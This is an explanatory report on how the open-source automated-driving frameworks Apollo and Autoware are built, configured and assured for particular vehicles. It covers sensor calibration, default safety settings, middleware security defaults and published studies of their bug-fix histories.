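# Safety and security assurance of the open-source driving frameworks Apollo and Autoware

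## What Apollo and Autoware are and what assuring them means

Apollo and Autoware are open-source software frameworks for automated driving. Each contains all the programs a vehicle needs to drive itself, from reading the sensors to commanding the steering and brakes, and anyone may download, change and install the code. The Chinese technology company Baidu leads Apollo. The Autoware Foundation, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, oversees Autoware. Neither project supplies a finished self-driving car, so a separate party, the integrator, has to fit the framework to a particular vehicle and particular roads. The integrator may be a company, a laboratory or a bus operator.

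Baidu says it began work on automated driving in 2013 and launched Apollo in 2017, and it claims more than 260,000 developers and 240 partner organisations. About 50 partners, including Ford, Nvidia and Microsoft, had joined around the time Baidu put the code on GitHub, according to Yicai Global's *Baidu's Self-Driving Car Platform Apollo Will Be Open to Developers*. The code carries the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The current version is 11.0, and Baidu's *Release 11.0* lists its target uses as package delivery, street sweeping, security patrols and campus shuttles. On 4 December 2026, a notice in the Chinese business newspaper 第一财经, *Apollo开放平台新版本发布会即将召开 最新开放式自动驾驶架构将全球首发*, gave 14 December as the launch date for Apollo 12.0 and for a low-speed package named 11.0 pro.

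Shinpei Kato, then an associate professor at Nagoya University, released Autoware in 2015 as a platform for researchers, according to the Japanese news report *自動運転ソフト「Autoware 2.0」公開 AI方式に対応、ティアフォーが開発主導* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Kato's company TIER IV has led development ever since, but in December 2018 it gave all its rights in the software to the newly founded Autoware Foundation, which now has 80 members. The licence is again Apache 2.0. In *Open source autonomous driving and Physical AI*, the foundation advertises uses ranging from passenger cars, robotaxis and city buses to forklifts and mining machines.

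Autoware's code has two layers. Autoware Core is the stable layer, which the Autoware Foundation maintains. Autoware Universe builds on Core with extra functions and experimental methods. An integrator can therefore tell roughly how stable a package is from its layer, though inclusion in Core is not a safety rating.

### From a laser reading to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road ahead of a campus shuttle. The shuttle's LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser light, returns a cloud of points, some of them on the pedestrian. Autoware's sensing component cleans the raw data and passes it on.

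Meanwhile, the localization module works out where the shuttle is. Jung, Paek and Kong (2025) compared localization and the steps after it in the two frameworks in *Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms*. Autoware matches the laser points against a stored map using the Normal Distributions Transform, which represents the map as many small probability distributions and looks for the position where the new points fit best. Apollo flattens the points into a bird's-eye image before aligning them. It also corrects its satellite position with signals from fixed reference stations. Both frameworks then combine their separate estimates with motion-sensor readings in a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to the less uncertain inputs.

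Perception turns the points on the pedestrian into an object with a position, a size and an orientation. Both frameworks use trained neural networks for this and also draw on camera and radar data. Prediction then estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. Apollo has a separate module for prediction, while Autoware does it inside perception.

Planning takes the shuttle's position and the predicted movements and produces a trajectory, a path with a speed for every point along it. In this case, the speed should fall to zero well short of the pedestrian. Autoware works on lane driving and parking in parallel and then activates one of them, whereas Apollo picks the scenario first and computes a trajectory only for that, which saves processing. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. For speed, both frameworks offer a PID controller, a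 standard controller that makes corrections based on the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. A last piece of software translates the commands into the format that the vehicle's electronics accept, and the shuttle brakes.

These modules are separate programs that rely on middleware to carry messages between them. If a module receives its data late, or never, the car may not brake for a pedestrian. Autoware uses ROS 2, a general robotics system, which sends messages through a standard named DDS. Apollo has used Baidu's own Cyber RT since version 3.5, according to Baidu's *Releases*. In the set-up that Jung and colleagues describe, DDS cuts a large message into packets, sends them through a network socket and reassembles them at the other end. Cyber RT writes the message into shared memory, where the receiving program reads it directly. This is faster, but the data can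 become corrupt if one program writes while another reads and nothing synchronises them.

The three researchers also found that, with messages the size of a high-end sensor's output, DDS took about 38 milliseconds and Cyber RT less than 2 microseconds. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers about half a metre in 38 milliseconds, so the delay is tolerable once but awkward if it recurs at several steps. Cyber RT used about 100 megabytes more memory. Neither lost a message. The researchers ran the test on a single computer with one version of DDS over one network protocol, so the speed gap in a carefully tuned vehicle could be much smaller.

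### What changed in Autoware 2.0

The chain from sensing to control suits planners that follow written rules but fits newer learned methods poorly, because an end-to-end model may go straight from camera images to a trajectory without needing half the steps. Developers of such models had no place in the chain to connect them. Autoware 2.0, which the foundation tagged on GitHub on 29 October 2026 and announced on 2 November, was meant to address this problem.

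Autoware's *Architecture 2.0* describes a new design made up of generators and a selector. A generator is any module, rule-based or learned, that outputs candidate trajectories, and several can run in parallel. The selector puts every candidate through a safety gate, which checks such things as traffic rules and the drivable area. The selector then ranks the candidates that pass and sends one to the controller. In the shuttle's case, a rule-based generator might propose stopping while a learned one proposes swerving behind the pedestrian. If the swerve crosses the kerb, the gate should reject it.

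This is attractive to anyone who has to show that a vehicle is safe, because a short list of explicit checks is far easier to examine than a neural network. But much of the safety argument then depends on the gate, which needs its own source of perception data. If it relies on the same perception output that missed the pedestrian, it will not detect that a trajectory goes straight through the pedestrian.

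The design is still mostly a plan. Autoware 2.0.0 does not launch the selector, and it runs only one generator at a time. The default is still the rule-based planner from the 1.x versions. Users can choose a learned one, the Diffusion Planner, with a launch setting, but according to Autoware's detailed design notes it produces only one candidate by default, so the selector would have little to choose from. Either planner's trajectory passes through an older component, the planning validator, before it reaches control. Someone who switches on the learned planner today therefore gets the validator's checks without the new safety gate or the simple rule-based backup planner, which the project has written but does not yet launch.

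Autoware is moving toward learned driving. In its *News* for 11 November 2026, the Autoware Foundation announced AutoE2E, an open end-to-end model that it intends to scale from driver assistance to driverless operation.

### Levels of automation and the operational design domain

The distance between driver assistance and driverless operation is large, and the usual way to describe it is the scale of the engineering body SAE International, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but a human watches the road throughout and remains the driver. At Level 4 the system does all the driving, and if something goes wrong it has to bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help. It has to manage this only within its operational design domain, or ODD: the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers intend it. (Labels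 such as "L2+" and "L2++" are the industry's own and do not appear on the SAE scale.)

An ODD can be very narrow. *Autoware.Auto V1.0.0 Release* describes an earlier branch of Autoware that the foundation used to demonstrate one ODD, automated valet parking, as a base for harder ones later. The campus shuttle's ODD might be one loop of road, below 20 km/h, in daylight and without snow, and nobody has claimed that the shuttle can drive outside those limits.

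openpilot, another open-source project, makes a useful comparison because it stops at Level 2. The American company comma.ai released it in 2016. It runs on a small device that owners add to an ordinary car, it supports more than 325 models, and a neural network predicts the car's path directly from camera images. Jung and colleagues class it as driver assistance and leave it out of their comparison for that reason. If openpilot overlooks a pedestrian, the person at the wheel is supposed to brake. The case for its safety leans heavily on that person, and on how well the device keeps them attentive. A driverless shuttle has nobody to lean on, although a safety driver usually fills the gap during testing.

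The same researchers credit both Apollo and Autoware with technology for Level 4 or higher. That is a fair description of what the projects aim at, but an SAE level applies to a driving feature in a vehicle, with a stated ODD, so source code alone does not have one.

### Safety, reliability, security and assurance

People often use these words loosely, and the differences matter for judging evidence.

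Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. The shuttle is safe in this respect if it consistently stops short of pedestrians, however they cross that road. Harm can come from a fault, such as a failed brake controller, and engineers call protection against this functional safety. Harm can also come from a system that has no fault but isn't good enough, such as a working detector that fails to recognise someone carrying a large umbrella. Engineers call protection against this safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF.

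Reliability means that the system keeps doing its job, for example that the perception module runs through a ten-hour shift without crashing or stalling. It differs from safety, although the two are easy to confuse. A planner that brakes half a second too late every time is reliable but unsafe. An unreliable system can also be safe, such as a shuttle that fails to leave the depot and so harms no one.

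Security deals with deliberate interference. If an outsider on the shuttle's internal network sends a false message that the shuttle accepts as real, causing it to ignore the pedestrian, security has failed even though every module did what its programmers intended.

Assurance is justified confidence in the other three, and the work of establishing that confidence. For the shuttle, it would mean tests, analyses and records that let an outsider, such as a regulator or insurer, check the claim that this vehicle will stop for pedestrians on this road in the rain. A safe vehicle may still have poor assurance if its operator has been careful but kept no records.

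### General software and a particular risk

As the example shows, the main difficulty with assuring an open framework is that safety depends on the particular vehicle and road. The projects publish software for vehicles in general, but any vehicle that could harm someone has its own weight, brakes, sensor positions, map and settings. The repository doesn't contain the shuttle's stopping distance or any record of the hedge that hides the crossing.

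Under Baidu's *Apollo Disclaimer*, users may receive the code "strictly for testing purposes", which seems inconsistent with its Apache licence. They accept it as is and are responsible for the results. Baidu accepts no legal obligation to correct errors or to notify anyone of a known defect. It advises testing on private roads or in car parks, in clear daylight, at no more than 30 mph (48 km/h) and "without moving obstacles", which rules out the pedestrian in front of the shuttle.

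Most of the jobs for which Baidu promotes version 11.0 are too, since a street sweeper or a campus shuttle meets moving obstacles all day. In the release notes for versions 6.0 to 9.0, Baidu warned that the models were for research only and that it did not encourage commercial use. It left that warning out of the notes for 10.0 and 11.0, while its marketing has moved towards deployment.

日本時事新聞 reported that the Autoware Foundation believes a finished self-driving vehicle requires decisions about the vehicle, sensors, computers, operating conditions and test methods as well as software, and that it has started a series of reference designs to document such combinations. TIER IV adds that operating Autoware takes a high degree of expertise. The company has a commercial interest in saying so because it sells products and services built on Autoware, but the claim is hard to dispute.

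Responsibility does not necessarily rest with the integrator alone. A defect in shared code can reach every vehicle that uses the code, and a small laboratory is poorly placed to find it. Default settings also reach many vehicles, because many users will leave them unchanged. But the division of responsibility does mean that a result about the framework cannot be applied directly to a vehicle. A bug in the repository may be harmless in a shuttle that never runs the affected module, and a flawless module can still be dangerous if it relies on a badly mounted sensor. Integrators can use evidence about a framework to decide what to check, but they still have to check their own vehicles.

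### The other Apollo

The name Apollo can also cause confusion because Baidu uses it for several things. One is the public framework. Another is a set of driver-assistance products for carmakers, such as Apollo City Driving Max, described in Baidu's *Autonomous Driving*. A third is the system in Baidu's robotaxis, which carry paying passengers.

Baidu's robotaxis differ from the public code in some documented ways. According to Baidu's *Apollo Automotive Robot*, the robotaxi system combines a large driving model, the Autonomous Driving Foundation Model (ADFM), with a purpose-built vehicle, the RT6. Baidu lists backups for perception, computing, localization, steering, braking, network connection and power, and a six-layer strategy for reaching a safe state when something fails. The public code has also included built-in responses to detected faults since version 10.0, from a warning up to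 emergency braking, but it has no counterpart to the backup steering and brakes, which are hardware. TechNode's *Baidu launches Apollo World model to train robotaxis in simulated environments* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Baidu unveiled Apollo World, a model that simulates interactive road environments to train and test autonomous vehicles.

It is much less clear where the two systems overlap. Gabriella (2024), in *Baidu launches Apollo Open Platform 10.0 to advance autonomous driving development*, described the public version 10.0 as an upgrade designed around ADFM, the model Baidu names for its robotaxi. Baidu's own notes for 10.0 do not mention ADFM. They describe camera-based detection networks that Baidu adapted from industry-standard models. The public code may have taken over ideas or parts from ADFM, or the name may have been mostly branding. The published descriptions do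 not settle which is true, and Baidu does not state in them how much code the two systems share.

The public Apollo and the robotaxis' software are best treated as separate systems with a common origin. When researchers make the public Apollo crash in a simulator, they learn about that version, and the robotaxis may or may not have the same flaw. The robotaxis' service record is equally weak evidence about a street sweeper that runs the code from GitHub.

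## How a framework is set up for a particular vehicle

The shuttle needs suitable hardware before the integrator installs any software. Both frameworks require drive-by-wire, meaning the steering, throttle and brakes respond to electronic commands. Autoware also requires an onboard computer and a LiDAR, while cameras, satellite positioning and a motion sensor are optional. The integrator then copies the code repository to hold local changes and describes the vehicle and its sensors in a set of files. The next steps are to link the software to the steering and brakes, prepare the maps, take the first drive and finally tune the system.

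### Describing the vehicle

Autoware includes a description of a sample vehicle for integrators to copy. The sample vehicle has a wheelbase of 2.79 metres and, with its overhangs, is 4.89 metres long and about 1.90 metres wide. The integrator has to measure the real vehicle and replace every figure, including the height, the wheel radius and the maximum steering angle. If a campus shuttle is 2.2 metres wide and the integrator leaves the sample widths in place, Autoware will plan for a vehicle 30 centimetres narrower than the real one.

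According to Autoware's *Vehicle dimensions*, the file format supports only the Ackermann model, in which the front wheels steer as in an ordinary car. The model does not have to match the vehicle's physics exactly, but a shuttle that steers with all four wheels would need either a rough approximation or new code.

Another file gives the dimensions of a box around the side mirrors. Autoware deletes LiDAR points inside this box so that it doesn't detect the mirrors as obstacles. If the box is too big, Autoware will also delete points from a person standing close to the side of the vehicle. A script uses the mirror file and the vehicle's dimensions to generate the settings for the filter that deletes these points. Autoware doesn't read the mirror file while driving, so a corrected measurement has no effect until someone runs the script again.

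Integrators describe the vehicle's dynamics in a file for the simulator. With the sample values, the vehicle responds to an acceleration command after 0.1 seconds and to a steering command after 0.24 seconds, and there is no measurement noise. According to Autoware's documentation, integrators should update these values, but the page on vehicle models doesn't explain how to measure the delays.

At this point the integrator can run the Planning Simulator, which Autoware describes as a basic test of the vehicle and sensor files. This shows whether the files load and whether the simulated shuttle can follow a route. It can't reveal a wrong wheelbase, because the simulator models the vehicle only from the values the integrator entered. A small tool in the ROS Index, the public catalogue of ROS packages, computes the minimum turning radius from the same file. Comparing the result with a turning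 circle measured in a car park would be an easy way to check the wheelbase and steering angle.

### Aligning the sensors

Intrinsic calibration determines a sensor's own properties, such as a camera's focal length and lens distortion. Extrinsic calibration determines where the sensor is mounted and which way it points, expressed as three distances and three angles. Autoware needs both to match a LiDAR point to the right pixel in a camera image.

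Autoware advises integrators to enter zero for all six extrinsic values until they have calibrated the sensor. This is convenient but a little risky, because zero is also a valid position and angle, so a forgotten placeholder looks like a calibrated value.

The first real values come from a tape measure or the vehicle's design drawings. The integrator then replays recorded sensor data in RViz, the ROS viewing program, and corrects the values by eye. According to Autoware's *Manual calibration for all sensors*, the clouds from two LiDARs should overlap, the ground should be flat and at height zero, and LiDAR points should fall on the same objects in the camera image. Each correction means editing a file, rebuilding the package and restarting the launch file. The result is a starting point for other tools and is not accurate enough for final use.

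To calibrate a LiDAR with a camera, the integrator uses the next tool to click on matching points in the point cloud and the image. The tool needs at least six pairs by default, a minimum the user can change, and then computes the camera's pose. The integrator views the result on screen, saves it and copies the numbers into the calibration file. The tool can save two result files for poses between different reference points, and only one of them fits the calibration file. Autoware's *Lidar-Camera calibration* gives no maximum acceptable error, even though a one-degree error misplaces an object 30 metres away by about half a metre. An automatic alternative uses printed marker boards. Autoware's *Calibrating your sensors* also lists a tool for pairing a LiDAR with a motion sensor, which estimates their relative position and the time offset between them.

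Autoware 2.0 also changed where these values are stored. Earlier versions kept each vehicle's calibration in a separate package and used the launch argument `vehicle_id`, a value supplied when the software starts, to select the right vehicle. The argument still exists but no longer selects a calibration, according to Autoware's *Sensor calibration files (formerly individual params)*. An operator with two shuttles now has to create a separate sensor model for each. If the operator relies on the old argument, both shuttles will load the same calibration with no obvious sign of a problem. Autoware's *Starting with TIER IV's CalibrationTools* documentation still directs integrators to the old package, which version 2.0 does not use.

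Each LiDAR needs driver settings as well as alignment. Autoware's sample entry for the left-hand LiDAR highlights the lines to replace, such as the sensor's name and network address, but not the maximum range, which is set to 5, presumably in metres. The accompanying text mentions range among the other necessary changes, but someone who edits only the highlighted lines could leave the sensor with a very short range.

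### Connecting the steering and brakes

Autoware connects to a vehicle's steering and brakes through a program called the vehicle interface. The sample vehicle includes a file for starting this program, but the file launches nothing, so the integrator has to create a vehicle interface or install an existing one for the same hardware. Autoware's *Creating vehicle interface* lists the messages the program must handle. It passes commands for steering, speed, gears and lights to the vehicle, and reports the vehicle's actual speed, steering and gear back to Autoware. Another message signals an emergency.

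The page understandably leaves out the detailed implementation, which depends heavily on the vehicle. This leaves the last link before the brakes almost entirely to the integrator, and the page includes no test of the finished interface on a real vehicle. Simple mistakes can matter a lot. Autoware expects speeds in metres per second, so if the shuttle reports kilometres per hour and nobody converts them, Autoware will read 18 km/h as 18 m/s, or about 65 km/h.

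The instructions also use message types from the `autoware_auto_vehicle_msgs` package, but according to the page on sensor models, which covers version 2.0, the speed report should use a type from `autoware_vehicle_msgs`. ROS 2 does not connect a sender and a receiver that use different types. An interface written from the wrong page would either fail to compile or leave Autoware without a speed reading.

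### Calibrating the throttle and brakes

Vehicles differ in the commands they accept. Autoware's *Control component design* gives the example of a golf cart that takes a steering angle and a speed, and another vehicle that needs voltages for its steering and motor and a hydraulic pressure for its brakes. For the second vehicle, the interface converts Autoware's commands with a lookup table and a PID controller. Someone has to fill in the table by finding out how strongly the vehicle responds to a given command, which is calibration in a different sense.

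Apollo also has such a table, called the control calibration table, which converts the acceleration or braking requested by the speed controller into a percentage of throttle or brake. Apollo's *How to Tune Control Parameters* describes two linked PID controllers that work alongside the table, one correcting the vehicle's position along its path and the other its speed. These controllers can partly compensate for a wrong table, but only after an error in position or speed has appeared.

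To measure the values in the table, the integrator first sets Apollo to control speed only and finds a long, flat road. A script then drives the vehicle with a series of commands. In the example from Apollo's *How to Update Vehicle Calibration for Throttle and Brakes*, the vehicle accelerates with a throttle command of 15, up to a limit of 5.2 metres per second, then slows with a brake command of 10. The integrator repeats each command several times, adjusts the commands to suit the vehicle, processes the recordings and plots the results. The integrator is then meant to check the plot "for any abnormality". If everything looks good, another script converts the results into the controller's format.

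The procedure leaves a good deal to judgement. It sets no tolerance for the finished table, includes no second set of drives to test the table's predictions, and doesn't specify a load, though a full shuttle will respond less to the same brake command than an empty one.

Baidu also offers an online calibration service with a more definite stopping rule. The integrator drives until 13 progress bars reach 100%, one for the total and 12 for different combinations of throttle and brake. Full bars show that the integrator has recorded enough data, but not that the resulting table is accurate. The default criteria come from the Lincoln MKZ, a saloon car, according to Apollo's *Vehicle Calibration Online Service*. The integrator has to adjust them for any other vehicle.

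### Maps

Autoware needs two maps of the place where it will drive. The point cloud map is a three-dimensional scan used for localization, and the vector map contains lanes, crossings, stop lines and traffic lights. A sample map is available for simulation, but the integrator has to make both maps of the real site with third-party tools. Autoware's set-up overview does not prescribe a check on either map.

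Errors in the vector map can disable parts of the planner. Autoware's *Planning component design* lists what each driving function needs, and the crosswalk function needs both a detected pedestrian and a crossing on the map. If the map omits a crossing, that function will never act there. The vehicle may still stop, because the functions for obstacles in its path and for people about to run into the road need only detected objects.

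### Parameter files and default settings

Once the vehicle has a description, a calibration and a map, most of the remaining choices are configuration options. In Autoware, each module's package contains default parameters, which a set of configuration packages overrides. Preset files switch whole modules on or off. Top-level launch arguments override lower-level ones. Autoware advises integrators to change parameters in their own copy of the configuration packages, because editing a value in the module's package may have no effect.

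However, Autoware's *System launch files* notes that the paths to the system parameter files are fixed, including the one for the program that handles emergency stops. A launch argument cannot change them, so the integrator has to edit the launch file itself.

Several of the shipped settings directly affect safety. The table gives their values from the set-up pages for Autoware 2.0, including *Planning launch files* and *Control launch files*.

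| Setting | Shipped value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed | 15 km/h | Highest planned speed |
| Object recognition | LiDAR only | Sensors used to detect people and vehicles |
| Obstacle stop, slow-down and cruise | On | Response to objects on or near the path |
| Surround obstacle checker | Off | Holds a stopped vehicle while something is close to it |
| Autonomous emergency braking | On | Braking as a backup to the planner |
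| Predicted path checker | Off | Collision check on the path the controller expects to follow |
| System monitor | On | Condition of the onboard computer |
| Separate controller values for each vehicle | Off | Tuning for individual vehicles in a fleet |

The low top speed is a sensible default. Leaving the surround obstacle checker off is harder to understand, because a shuttle spends much of its day at stops with people getting on and off. The launch page gives no reason for this setting. The LiDAR-only setting could also surprise an integrator who has calibrated several cameras. Autoware will use a camera to read traffic lights, but it will not use the cameras to detect pedestrians until the integrator selects a different launch file.

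The Autoware project acknowledges the limits of these defaults. Its planning design explicitly excludes a complete driving system and a guarantee of absolute safety from its goals, because the project expects users to extend the planner for their own operational design domain.

### Choosing the Diffusion Planner

A single option can change several parts of Autoware. An integrator who wants to try the learned Diffusion Planner on the shuttle starts Autoware with `planning_setting:=diffusion_planner`. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Diffusion Planner for Autoware*, this replaces the module that generates the trajectory, the input of the planning validator that checks it, and the diagnostics graph. This last file determines how Autoware combines health reports from its modules into a judgement about the whole system.

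Changing them together means the integrator doesn't have to remember all three changes. The validator reads trajectories from a named channel, and if it kept reading the old planner's channel, it would receive nothing from the new one. But the option therefore alters both the planner and its monitors. If the shuttle reports fewer faults after the switch, it may be driving better, or the new graph may be checking different things. Tests of the monitoring under the old planner don't necessarily apply under the new one.

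The option also disables the crosswalk, obstacle-stop and surround-check functions. The launch diagram in Autoware's planning pages places them in the rule-based branch, which Autoware does not start when the learned planner is on. An integrator who had turned on the surround obstacle checker for the bus stops would lose it. The same branch contains the module that smooths and limits speed, and the page does not specify whether the 15 km/h cap still holds.

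The documentation of the monitors is also scattered. The planning page covers the validator but leaves out the diagnostics graph. Autoware's page on system launch files gives a default graph and a way to replace it, but doesn't mention the choice of planner. An integrator who has written a custom graph for the shuttle can't tell from these two pages which graph will apply after switching planners.

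Another setting determines whether the validator publishes a failed trajectory anyway, stops publishing, or repeats the last trajectory that passed, according to Autoware's *Planning Validator*. With the first option, the validator reports the problem but the controller still receives the bad trajectory, so the integrator needs to know which option is active.

One of the learned planner's settings made it ignore objects of unknown type by default in an older Autoware parameter list, which covers models up to September 2025. If that is still the default, objects that the shuttle detects but cannot classify would not influence the planned path. TIER IV trained the models on its own data, and the Autoware Foundation acknowledges that nobody has publicly characterised their performance on other vehicles.

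### Network and security settings

Autoware's modules exchange messages that are too large for Linux's default network buffers. Its documentation therefore tells integrators to raise the buffer limit from 208 kibibytes to 2 gibibytes, and warns that point clouds and images will otherwise fail to arrive. It also gives a command for checking the new settings and shows the exact output to expect. The sensor and brake calibrations would benefit from equally clear checks.

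The same page supplies a sample configuration that keeps all messages inside one computer. This is useful protection, but only if the whole framework runs on a single machine. Autoware's *Performance troubleshooting* tells users with several computers to skip the check for it. It also explains that flickering point clouds may come from another machine publishing on the same channel. Autoware treats this as a performance problem, but it also means that a module may accept data from a computer that should not be sending it.

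ROS 2 can prevent this with authentication, which verifies the sender of a message, and encryption, which hides the content. Both are off until someone sets a master switch, even when the necessary certificates are present. Even then, a program with a faulty security configuration will start without protection unless the integrator also sets the security strategy to `Enforce`. Autoware's page on message settings does not mention authentication or encryption. An integrator who follows it exactly will have working communication, but any program that can reach the network can take part.

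Autoware can also run on Zenoh, an alternative middleware that can connect to the cloud over the internet. This makes security more pressing, but Autoware's page on Zenoh has no security settings either. ROS 2's *Setting up security* points to a separate tool that generates access control, authentication and encryption settings for Zenoh.

Apollo leaves security to the integrator who deploys it. The README for versions up to 10.0 states that the published source code "will be integrated with cybersecurity defense strategy in the deployment", but does not describe that strategy. In the simulator guide *How to Collect Data with Control Calibration Sensor*, users open Dreamview, Apollo's operator interface, in a browser. The README does not specify which computers should be able to open Dreamview or whether it should require a login. The integrator should settle both questions before connecting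 the vehicle's computer to a shared network.

### The first drive

Once Autoware is running, the shuttle needs a starting position, which satellite positioning can supply automatically or the operator can mark on the map. The operator then sets a destination, checks that a route appears and presses a button marked AUTO. According to Autoware's overview, the vehicle should now drive along the calculated path. The next step is to tune the parameters for the vehicle and its surroundings.

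This order is understandable because some tuning requires a moving vehicle and the default top speed limits the danger. However, the overview does not mention a safety driver, a closed site or a brake test before the first drive. Autoware has tools that could catch problems earlier, but the overview does not require using them before driving. These tools include the Planning Simulator and two modes described in Autoware's *Launch files*, one for replaying recorded sensor data through chosen modules and one for driving in a digital copy of the environment.

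Apollo's README is more cautious. It warns that the software "needs to be calibrated and configured perfectly" before a drive, and it recommends installing version 1.0 first and working up to the version the integrator wants. Version 1.0 only follows recorded satellite positions and is meant for an enclosed site, so the integrator can test the steering, brakes and positioning before more complicated functions depend on them. This approach is sound in principle, but the integrator may struggle to run software from 2017 on a current computer, and the README doesn't specify what tests a vehicle must pass before moving to the next version.

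Each round of tuning also changes the vehicle, so earlier drives tested a different configuration. In *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis...*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a group of teams sharing Hongqi electric cars running Apollo store a snapshot of the configuration with the record of every drive, along with the software state, the condition of the vehicle and the traffic situation. Their evidence for the method is preliminary, but a shuttle operator could adopt it with little effort. If a shuttle brakes too late on a drive in March, the operator can check whether it was running the same settings in February.

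## What the public code and its bug records show

A shuttle operator's own records cover one vehicle, but the public Apollo and Autoware repositories document years of faults that other people have found. Both projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report problems as issues. Developers submit repairs as pull requests, which the maintainers merge if they accept them. The code changes and discussions stay public, so researchers can work out what went wrong.

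### What developers had repaired by 2019

Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, searched the merged pull requests up to July 2019 for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault" and found 766 candidates. Two of the researchers examined each one separately and then settled their disagreements. The final list has 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, though the Autoware count falls to 211 without duplicates. The researchers sorted the bugs into 13 root causes (the mistake a developer made) and 20 symptoms (what a user would notice).

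Faulty algorithms caused 139 bugs (27.86%) and incorrect configuration caused 136 (27.25%), together more than half the list. Garcia and colleagues used "configuration" for the files that control compiling, compatibility and installation, such as those for Docker, which packages software with everything it needs to run. The second figure therefore does not include errors in options an integrator sets, such as the shuttle's top speed.

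Their cross-table of causes and symptoms lets readers work out what the configuration bugs did. The driving row below combines eight of the symptoms in that table, including errors in speed, stopping, turning and lane position.

| Symptom | Configuration bugs | Algorithm bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Software would not build or install | 79 | 0 |
| Crash | 13 | 12 |
| Component would not start | 8 | 3 |
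| Wrong display | 10 | 15 |
| Wrong driving | 5 | 70 |
| Report named a safety or security problem | 3 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 18 | 37 |
| Total | 136 | 139 |

Of the 136 configuration bugs, 79 (58%) stopped the software from building, and these made up 97.5% of all the build failures in the study. They take up engineers' time but can't cause a crash, because software that doesn't build can't run on a vehicle. Only five configuration bugs affected driving. Three changed the vehicle's speed, one its stopping and one its trajectory. Half of the algorithm bugs affected driving, which makes them far more dangerous by this measure.

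The crashes and failed launches are harder to judge, because the bug reports rarely include what the vehicle would have done. If the localization software crashes in the depot, the shuttle stays there, but on the road the outcome depends on how well the rest of the system responds. Even if every crash, failed launch and safety-marked bug were dangerous, the total for configuration would rise only to 29.

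Autoware had 102 configuration bugs and Apollo had 34. Much of the difference probably comes from ROS, since Autoware's developers had to make large changes to stay compatible with new ROS releases. An integrator can learn more from this difference about the work of upgrading than about the risk of driving.

Across all causes, 140 bugs affected driving, 100 in Apollo and 40 in Autoware. Garcia and colleagues warn against concluding that Apollo drove worse, because its developers may have looked harder for such bugs. Of the 140 bugs, 90 were in planning. For instance, one Autoware developer reported that the steering became unstable at the last point of a route, which for a shuttle is often a stop where people are waiting. Planning also had more bugs overall than perception, 135 compared with 83, although researchers who tested driving software had concentrated on object detection.

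The study also lists 22 bugs in the sensor calibration tools, 11 in each framework. Only one of them led to errors in handling obstacles. This is mildly reassuring about the tools, but it doesn't show how often integrators calibrate their sensors badly, because those numbers are private. Another bug prevented an Autoware utility from saving its parameters, which could affect even an integrator who had done everything right.

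Garcia and colleagues labeled a bug as a safety or security issue only where the report itself did, and they found five cases, or 1%. The low figure reflects how developers write bug reports. Someone who fixes a wrong speed limit at a U-turn usually describes the error without mentioning the risk of hitting an oncoming car.

### The larger count from 2025

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended the record to November 2023 and classified 1,331 bug fixes, 338 in Apollo and 993 in Autoware. Joshua Garcia worked on both studies and the periods overlap, so it updates the earlier work and is not an independent check.

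The team included only pull requests that changed a single file. This makes repairs easier to classify but leaves out those that touched several parts of a framework. In the 2020 study, repairs to algorithms averaged 104 lines, so the filter may well have excluded some of the most serious problems.

Changes to path planning were the most common repair, at 22.9%, followed by corrections to the flow of data between parts of the software, at 13.6%. Fixes to configuration and environment settings accounted for 7.3%, and fixes to the build process for 6.2%.

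The older figure of 27.25% counts causes of bugs, while the newer 7.3% counts types of repair, so the fall doesn't mean that the projects solved their configuration problems. A single cause can need several types of repair. For bugs with a configuration cause, Chen and colleagues recorded 121 configuration repairs, 51 build repairs and 35 repairs to the way modules work together. Their configuration category is also wider than the old one and includes options that adapt the system to different operating conditions, but it still covers only mistakes that someone corrected in the public code. It can't be used to identify which permitted settings would make a vehicle misbehave. ConfVE, a separate testing tool, is meant to find those settings.

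The combined percentages mostly describe Autoware, which supplied three quarters of the repairs. Path planning accounted for 27.3% of Autoware's repairs but only 9.2% of Apollo's. Connections between modules accounted for 12.4% of Apollo's repairs and 4.6% of Autoware's. Part of the difference may arise because Autoware accepted more contributions from outsiders, while Apollo's maintainers mostly merged the work of Baidu employees. If Baidu's engineers fix a problem before they publish the code, there will be no bug report for it.

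For the shuttle, the most useful details concern particular manoeuvres. Developers changed the handling of obstacle avoidance 98 times, stopping and parking 88 times, and speed 76 times. Just over half the planning entries concerned the behaviour path planner, which works out the vehicle's path. That planner is a sensible place to concentrate tests, but it is not necessarily the worst code in the framework, since a component with many repairs has also had many people looking at it.

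Security repairs made up 0.2% of the total and safety improvements 0.5%. As in the older study, these labels leave out many relevant repairs. For example, a repair that makes the vehicle stop for an obstacle may be labelled as path planning.

### What openpilot adds

openpilot has a different pattern of bugs. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) summarises a study in which Tang and colleagues collected 235 bugs from openpilot's pull requests, issues and Discord discussions. The largest group, 31.48% or about 74 bugs, involved the interface with particular car models. Planning and control came next at 25.95%, or about 61.

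The nearest equivalent in the 2020 study is the code for the CAN bus, the network that carries commands to a vehicle's electronics. That code had 14 of the 499 bugs, or 2.8%. openpilot's public project has to support hundreds of car models, whereas Autoware leaves each integrator to write or find a vehicle interface. The corresponding bugs are likely to be in private code, where researchers can't count them, so the low share probably doesn't mean that Apollo and Autoware connect to vehicles ten times more reliably than openpilot does.

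The two studies use different categories, so the ratio is rough. But an integrator who looked only at the Apollo and Autoware figures would spend too little time testing the link to the steering and brakes.

### Reports that remain open

Garcia, Chen and their colleagues counted fixes that the maintainers had merged, so their figures exclude unfixed problems, however serious.

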